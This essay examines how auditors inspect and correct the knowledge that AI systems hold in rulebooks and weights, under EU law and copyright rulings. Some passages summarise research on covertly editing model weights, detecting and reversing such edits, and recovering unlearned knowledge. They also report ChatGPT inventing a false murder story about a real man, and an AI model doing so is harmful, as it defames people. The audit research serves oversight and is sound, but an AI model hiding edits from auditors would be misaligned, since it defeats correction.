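The lender might use a language model that consults 60 written rules, which the model drafted from past loans. (This example is invented.) The auditor reads all 60 in an hour and notices Rule 31: "Lower the score by 10 points if the applicant regularly sends money to relatives abroad." No rule covers payments within the country. The auditor now knows that the rulebook treats the two kinds of payment differently, and which line to change. The auditor has not yet tested whether the model applies Rule 31, or whether applicants' names, which no rule mentions, also affect its scores.

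A concept bottleneck model would instead turn each applicant's bank records into six named values, such as "steady income" and "high fixed costs", and add them up with fixed weights. The auditor can read the weights and see that no concept refers to origin. In the strict design, only these six values can affect the score, but a value may carry more information than its name suggests (leakage). To test for this, the auditor changes the destination of the payments and checks whether any of the values change. If "high fixed costs" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and has a weight of −1.5, the log odds of approval fall by 0.45, which cuts the odds by about 36%. The auditor then knows which concept is responsible, but not why the network raises its value for payments abroad.

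With an ordinary neural network, the auditor has nothing to read. The paired applications still measure the effect of a name or a destination as precisely as in the other two systems, but the auditor can't look for details that nobody thought to vary. A classifier trained on the network's activations might show that they contain information about origin, but this would not prove that the score depends on it.

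### Deleting an entry to see whether it matters

Reading Rule 31 doesn't show whether the model uses it, or whether the weights contain the same bias. The auditor can learn some of this by deleting the rule and running the same applications again. Suppose the model approves 46% of 400 past applicants who regularly sent money abroad, and 56% once Rule 31 is deleted. With the rule still deleted, the auditor edits the applications so that the money goes to relatives in the same country, and approvals rise to 60%. Sending the money abroad therefore lowers these applicants' approval rate by 14 percentage points. Rule 31 accounts for 10 of them, and the other 4 come from something else, such as another rule or the weights.

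Deletion can miss a rule that the model does read, if the weights or a second rule contain the same knowledge. Reversing the rule, so that it raises the score by 10 points, helps to separate the possibilities:

| After deleting the rule | After reversing the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change | Answers change | The model depends on the rule |
| No change | Answers change | The model reads the rule but has the same knowledge elsewhere |
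| No change | No change | The model ignores the rule, never retrieves it, or rejects the reversed version as absurd |

Testing 60 rules one at a time takes 60 reruns, but testing every pair for duplicates takes 1,770. Grouping the rules by topic and deleting each group together would be quicker. Even then, the test covers only the 400 people in the sample, and a rule with no effect on them could still decide the case of someone with quite different finances.

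### Who changed an entry, and how to undo it

Gao and colleagues include provenance in their five-part record because nobody can audit, correct or retire knowledge without it. Provenance should list any other entries that a claim came from. The record's status should also show whether the claim was an observation, an inference or only a hypothesis, because readers can otherwise mistake a model's confident guess for a fact.

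The history of Rule 31 might look like this:

| Version | Date | Changed by | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March 2026 | The model | Lower the score by 5 points if the applicant regularly sends money to relatives. | Repayment records for 3,000 loans |
| 2 | 11 May 2026 | A credit analyst | Lower the score by 10 points if the applicant regularly sends money to relatives abroad. | None given |
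| 3 | 5 October 2026 | A compliance officer | Version 1 restored | The auditor's deletion test |

The auditor could not have learned from version 2 alone that a person introduced the distinction without giving any evidence for it. Because the distinction came from the analyst, the lender should check the analyst's other edits. If it had come from the loan records, the lender would have to look for the same pattern in everything else the model learned from them.

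Restoring version 1 takes a moment, but it doesn't repair everything that version 2 affected. The model may have drafted other rules from version 2, and the lender can find these only if their provenance lists version 2 as a source. The lender also has to reconsider the people it refused between May and October. To identify them, it needs a log of which version of the rulebook the model used for each decision.

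### Detecting edits to weights

A version history covers only the changes that people make through the store. Someone with access to a model's files can alter its weights without leaving a visible trace. If the regulator holds a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code calculated from the whole file) of the approved weights, the auditor can recalculate it and detect any change. The fingerprint doesn't show what changed, though, and auditors often have no trusted earlier version to compare with.

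Researchers have therefore looked for signs of editing in the weights themselves. Earlier methods needed a list of facts that someone might have changed, but the method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* does not. It puts an edited matrix into the model, feeds in five meaningless tokens, and trains the other weights in the same layer so that the model outputs the answer the edit inserted. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model output the inserted answer for 88.5% to 99.7% of unseen edits, depending on the model and editing method. For kinds of facts absent from training, it did so at least 85% of the time.

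These figures assume that the auditor knows someone edited the model and which matrix they changed. In the main experiments, each model also had only one edit, made with ROME or a close variant. There is weaker evidence that an auditor can tell an edited matrix from an untouched one. The researchers removed up to 15 of a matrix's strongest mappings, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same ordinary text. An edited GPT-J gave 2.46 on average and an unedited one gave 1.37. For a Llama 3 model, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would catch an edit or raise a false alarm.

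Removing the strongest mappings also undid many of the edits, because an edit tends to dominate the matrix it changes. With the best number of removals for each model, this restored the original answer for 94.5% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% for Qwen 2.5. Llama 3's scores on six general tasks stayed about the same.

The old answers can come back because editing often leaves them in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask, a fixed pattern that selects some of the edited weights. Applying it reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits it was trained on and more than 70% of other edits. Applying it during editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that these methods suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it, which would also explain why the edits have so few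 ripple effects.

An auditor may not need access to a model's weights to recover the answer it gave before an edit. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable signal that steers a model back towards that answer when added to its input. Across three models and five editing methods, the signal recovered the original answer for 80% of edited facts that were not used to train it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call such edits superficial. They found that edited models with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests were still prone to giving the original answer, and traced this partly to attention heads in later layers.

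Suppose the lender tells the auditor it has edited out a false claim about residents of one district. These results give the auditor good reason to try to recover the claim. Recovering it would show that the claim is still in the model, but not that an ordinary application would elicit it. The methods also target single facts, and it is unclear how well they would work on a general tendency to give some applicants lower scores.

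### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Most of these duties are not yet in force. Under the original Act, every rule would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the lender's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

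One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications a developer can follow to be presumed compliant. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as ready, on quality management. A private lender whose model is already in use when the duties start must meet them only if the model's design later changes significantly.

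Four of the duties bear on the auditor's question:

- Documentation: Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, and regular updates afterwards. Its contents, which Annex IV lists, include the system's general logic, the relevance of its parameters, the origin of its training data, signed test reports and later changes.
- Logging: Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Organisations that use it have to keep the logs for at least six months under Article 26.
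- Transparency: Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Information that helps to explain the output is necessary only "where applicable".
- Human oversight: Article 14 requires that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

None of these provisions requires readable knowledge. A developer could meet them with an opaque network, good documentation and well-trained staff. A loan officer can interpret a score of 540 as a refusal, and overrule it, without knowing what the model learned about payments abroad. The technical documentation isn't a shared store, because the model doesn't use it.

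The logging duty also leaves a gap for systems that do have a readable store. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, meaning changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or the system's purpose. It doesn't mention edits to stored knowledge. A lender whose staff regularly correct a rulebook could describe these corrections in advance, since Annex IV allows for planned changes, and log each one anyway. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and models work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs don't capture. For example, they would not show whether anyone had reviewed the analyst's change to Rule 31.

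Other parts of the Act help people question a decision. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to lending until December 2027, so it is uncertain how much applicants can use this right before then. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, if they need it for their work. The 2026 amendment also lets more organisations, including lenders, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. Without such data, the auditor could test invented pairs of applications but could not compare approval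 rates between real groups.

### Whether testing makes reading unnecessary

The Act's emphasis on test reports fits the common objection that a model's behaviour matters more than what inspection finds. A refusal harms the applicant whatever the rulebook contains. Behavioural tests work on any model, including one with a bias in its weights that is missing from its rulebook. An auditor who only read that rulebook could be falsely reassured. Even the deletion test is a behavioural test, so an auditor can't determine by reading alone whether the model discriminates.

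Tests have trouble with rare cases, however. If a fault affects a share $p$ of applications, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen applications all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a rule penalises payments to one country and applies to one applicant in 10,000. An auditor who tests 3,000 applications has a 74% chance of including nobody the rule applies to, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone who reads the 60 rules will find this one within an hour, and can then write applications that trigger it.

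This reply works only if the store is short enough to read and the fault is in the store. Nobody could review Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts in an hour, although an auditor could search their names for countries and religions. If paired applications get different scores, the auditor should go by the scores, even if the rulebook shows no fault.

Reading is more useful again once the tests have found a difference. A lender with a rulebook can correct Rule 31 the same afternoon and rerun the tests to see how much of the difference remains. If the lender used an opaque network instead, it would probably have to retrain the network and then test it much more widely, because retraining may have changed how the network treats other applicants.

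## Who may own, correct or delete learned knowledge

The lender can correct Rule 31 in an afternoon because it owns the rulebook and its staff may edit it. The applicants it refused can't edit the rulebook, and the analyst who wrote version 2 probably has no claim to the wording. It is easy to confuse who owns an expert's contribution, who owns the store, and who may demand a change.

Suppose a hospital's language model keeps a playbook that a software company hosts. A doctor has added a correction about simvastatin, and the model has used old letters to draft an entry that wrongly says a patient, Maria Keller, is allergic to penicillin. Employment law and the doctor's contract determine who owns the correction, and the hospital's contract with the software company determines who owns the playbook. Keller owns none of it, but data protection law entitles her to have the entry about her corrected.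 That law gives nobody a similar right over the simvastatin entry, because it isn't about a person.

### The right to correct a false statement

Keller's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 16 requires the organisation responsible for the data to correct inaccurate information about her without undue delay. Article 17 requires it to erase information about her in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the information or never had a lawful reason to use it. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for records that the law requires an organisation to keep. The hospital might therefore refuse to erase Keller's medical record, but it would still have to correct the allergy entry. Under Article 19, it must also tell anyone who received the data about the correction, unless that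 is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Most of the work of correcting a text entry takes minutes. Someone changes the line, checks other entries that drew on it, and rebuilds the search index, which may still contain the old wording. The version history is harder to handle because a log that keeps every earlier version also keeps the error, such as a false allergy in a patient's record. A valid erasure request must therefore cover the log too. The log can still show that someone removed an entry, when, and at whose request.

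The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to enforce the same rights against chatbots. In April 2024 it filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person too.

In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had given Holmen a false story in which he murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

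The model's weights may never have contained a claim about Holmen and murder, only a tendency to answer questions about little-known people with something that resembles a news story. In that case there is nothing to erase, and the developer would have to teach the model something new, such as to say that it doesn't know who Holmen is.

### Whether weights contain personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them. On this view, gdpr.blog.hu (2024) explains, people's rights can't apply to the model itself, but people can still demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs. Unlawful training also wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

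The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed that December in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). The Irish authority had asked it when a model counts as anonymous. As Slaughter and May explain, authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether someone attacks it or just asks it questions. Authorities have to consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use.

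The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and a tiny chance per answer may become a large one for somebody who asks many questions. If a model reveals somebody's address in one answer in 100,000, asking 200,000 questions has an 86% chance of revealing it at least once.

Evidence favours the EDPB's position over Hamburg's general rule. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Splitting the text into tokens had not prevented this. Hamburg may still be right about particular models, which the EDPB's test allows for.

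Both views let Holmen demand an end to the false answer, but they differ on what would be enough. Hamburg would accept a reliable filter on the output. Under the EDPB's test, a filter counts only as far as people can't get round it, and it is useless once a developer has published the weights. The penalties differ as well. A&O Shearman note that authorities can impose fines, temporary limits or the erasure of unlawfully processed data, and the opinion allows them in serious cases to order the erasure of a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

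### How completely unlearning removes knowledge

A developer can be sure of removing the influence of certain data by retraining a model from scratch without it, but few could afford to do this for every deletion request. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. They split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. With 20 parts, deleting a record means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which would badly weaken a language model.

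Most researchers therefore try to make a finished model forget, which they call unlearning. A common method trains the model a little further to minimise

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's prediction error on the text it should forget, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is its error on other text. The minus sign makes training increase the first error, while the second term protects the model's other abilities.

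A model that has been made to unlearn a subject usually fails questions about it. This could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model has stopped giving it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by making models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tuning them on some of those facts, and asking about the rest. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the models the remaining facts, because none followed from the others. But the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on them, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

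Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights, which engineers often do to save memory, can bring back knowledge the model had unlearned. When the unlearning method was designed to protect the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge remained before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change. A company could therefore restore the knowledge by accident when it rounds the weights to run the model on cheaper hardware.

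Later work has done better, but it requires a lot of computing power. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues took a model that had unlearned something, partly randomised the weights of a copy, and trained the copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. In their tests, this resisted recovery of the knowledge about as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing power. A developer could save up requests and run such a procedure once or twice a year, but the requirement to act "without undue delay" hardly allows such long waits.

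Anyone can check that the allergy is gone from Keller's entry. Holmen can only keep asking questions, and neither his questions nor a developer's own tests would rule out a recovery like the ones above. But if the hospital had also fine-tuned the model on its letters, correcting the playbook would leave the allergy in the weights, and Keller would be in much the same position as Holmen.

### Lyrics and photographs

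The same question about what a model contains also arises in copyright law. Two European courts gave opposite answers to it a week apart in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine well-known authors. It argued that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics and would reproduce large parts of them verbatim in response to a simple request (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court agreed and found a reproduction both in the model and in the chatbot's answers, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). It held that an exception for text and data mining covered preparing training material but not the training itself.

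According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter could satisfy the first part of the order, but the second concerns the weights, so compliance is constrained by the limits of unlearning. On a point relevant to correction, the court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

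Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its narrower remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this test (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The judge rejected the claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

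The Munich and London judgments conflict less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, the model output lyrics almost word for word, whereas the London judge accepted that Stable Diffusion contained no photographs. A court could consistently hold that a model copies only the works people can extract from it. The EDPB's test for personal data works in roughly the same way.

The British appeal should address a continuing legal disagreement over whether an infringing copy must itself contain a copy. Getty argues that it need not, and the judge allowed an appeal on the point because of its "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. If Getty wins, a model could infringe because of how its developer trained it, even if nobody can extract a picture from it. Popple and Acton (2026) add that Stability may not appeal against the limited findings of trade mark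 infringement against it. The appeal can't settle whether training in the UK is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim. Hogan Lovells list appeals as pending in both the London case and the one at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

Munich's regional court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still contains the song. After a 30-page discussion of American law, the court also found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States. A ruling from the EU's top court may soon matter more. In November 2026, an adviser to that court suggested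 that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though the court doesn't have to follow such advice.

### The judgement of Westlaw's editors

An American case bears more directly on experts' knowledge. Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, adds headnotes to court opinions, each a short statement of one point of law linked to the passage that supports it. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions.

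In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS trained its model. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that they graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They based questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore passed on the Westlaw editors' judgement as well as their words, giving the model indirect feedback from experts who had never agreed to teach it.

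ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from opinions, which have no copyright, and never the headnotes. The appeals court still ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. It found the headnotes original enough for copyright and rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market. ROSS had used the material for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge had compared with the memos and the opinions.

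Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize. If one company owns the most accurate summary of a legal point, others may struggle to teach a model the same point. The court answered that choosing and phrasing these points takes a creative spark.

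ROSS asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ROSS, which closed in 2021, plans to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts few such cases. ROSS's system did not generate text, so it is unclear how far the ruling extends to language models. A company that copied a rival's playbook to build a competing assistant would be much closer to ROSS's position.

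### What an employer keeps when an expert leaves

Thomson Reuters brought that case, not the editors who wrote the headnotes. American and British copyright law normally gives employers the rights to what employees write for their jobs. The hospital would therefore usually own the wording of the simvastatin correction, rather than the doctor. A freelance pharmacist would be more likely to keep the copyright unless the contract transferred it.

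Entries that a model writes alone may have no copyright owner. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler credited to a machine. If the same reasoning applies to a playbook like ACE's, another hospital that obtained a copy could reproduce the model's entries without infringing copyright. An expert who rewrites an entry can gain copyright in the changes if they are original enough.

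Copyright, where it applies, protects only the wording. Nobody owns the fact that clarithromycin blocks an enzyme, so a competitor can restate it. Companies rely on trade secret law to protect the content. In the EU, information qualifies if it is secret, it is commercially valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A skill file describing a factory's unpublished method for calibrating pumps could qualify, but a well-known drug interaction could not.

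Trade secret law also lets workers keep some of what they learn. The EU's directive does not let employers use it to limit employees' use of experience and skills honestly gained in their normal work. The doctor can move to another hospital and write the same correction there from memory, but can't take the playbook. It can be hard to tell a skill from a trade secret, and writing the knowledge down may strengthen the employer's claim. An engineer's feel for a machine is a skill, but a four-page file describing it looks like a company document.

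An expert who resigns takes their tacit knowledge with them, which gives them some bargaining power. But if a model has turned two years of their corrections into written rules, much of that knowledge stays with the employer. German law makes employers pay for employees' patentable inventions, but such a rule would rarely count as one. Experts who want payment, credit or a say in later uses generally have to negotiate for it.

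Some disputes have started over who owns learned knowledge. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI had asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, after removing confidential material. The contractors had to decide for themselves what was confidential. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, warned that this exposed AI companies to trade secret claims. The contractors were also at risk, since the documents may have belonged to their employers.

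Collective bargaining has produced clearer terms for performers. In 2025, American video-game actors ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires their consent before a studio uses an AI replica of them. They can also suspend that consent during a strike. A union of pharmacists or engineers could ask for similar control over skill files made from its members' corrections. That control would be harder to apply because a playbook entry may combine the advice of ten people, while a replica is recognisably one actor.

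### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Employment and copyright law assign rights to a particular owner, such as a company or an author, so they fit poorly with knowledge that a people has held in common for generations, such as a language or the uses of a plant. Often either no individual wrote it or any copyright would have expired long ago.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for governing Indigenous data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control differs most from ordinary practice, because it gives the community a continuing say in how others use its data, even data that is already public. The principles bind only organisations that adopt them, because they are not law.

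In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition model. It refused to release them as open data. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku acts as guardian of the data instead of owner and grants access for projects that benefit Māori people.

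Te Hiku's terms work well for material it controls, because anyone who wants the recordings has to accept them. They can't stop a company from training a model on the language from other sources. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on audio from the web that included te reo Māori, Te Hiku's engineers objected that nobody had asked the community. A readable store could have recorded where each piece of knowledge came from and on what terms, though it wouldn't have prevented the training. When knowledge is stored in weights, the community may be unable to show that a model used its recordings.

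### Whose version the model uses

Readable knowledge is easier to correct and delete than knowledge in weights, and people can check the result. It is also much easier to copy. A whole playbook may fit in one long email. GEPA's prompts carried over from one company's model to another's, so stolen notes would probably be useful straight away. A thief can copy a file of weights too, but would need the whole file and could not easily separate out the hospital's own knowledge. The hospital has to weigh the risk of copying against the benefit of letting experts and auditors read the playbook, because anyone who can read it can also copy it.

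Control over edits is a harder problem, because experts disagree. For example, the blood-pressure drug amlodipine raises the amount of simvastatin in the body, though less than clarithromycin does. A pharmacist might want every patient on amlodipine to switch to another statin, while a cardiologist might prefer a lower dose of simvastatin. If both label training examples, the model will learn a mixture of their views that neither chose. A playbook improves on this by making the disagreement visible. But if the entry can give only one default, whoever has the final say decides what the model advises for every later patient.

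The hospital could record both opinions, with the conditions under which each applies, and could also have the model present both to the doctor on duty. This works for a real difference of opinion but not for a mistake, since giving equal space to a correct dose and a wrong one would be dangerous. Someone still has to judge which of the two a disagreement is.

An owner can misuse the power to edit. Suppose a doctor's warning about a drug leads to fewer prescriptions, so a manager deletes it. Deleting it from a playbook takes a few seconds, while removing it from an opaque model would take an engineer and leave doubt about whether the model's other answers had changed. A version history exposes the deletion only if the manager can't alter the history and someone outside the manager's control reads it.

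The hospital should therefore separate the right to edit from ownership. It could require a second specialist to approve any change to a safety warning, let the original author attach an objection that stays with the entry, and give an outside body a copy of the log. Keller can enforce a correction through a regulator, but the doctor has no equivalent right to keep a true warning in the store unless the hospital's own rules provide one.
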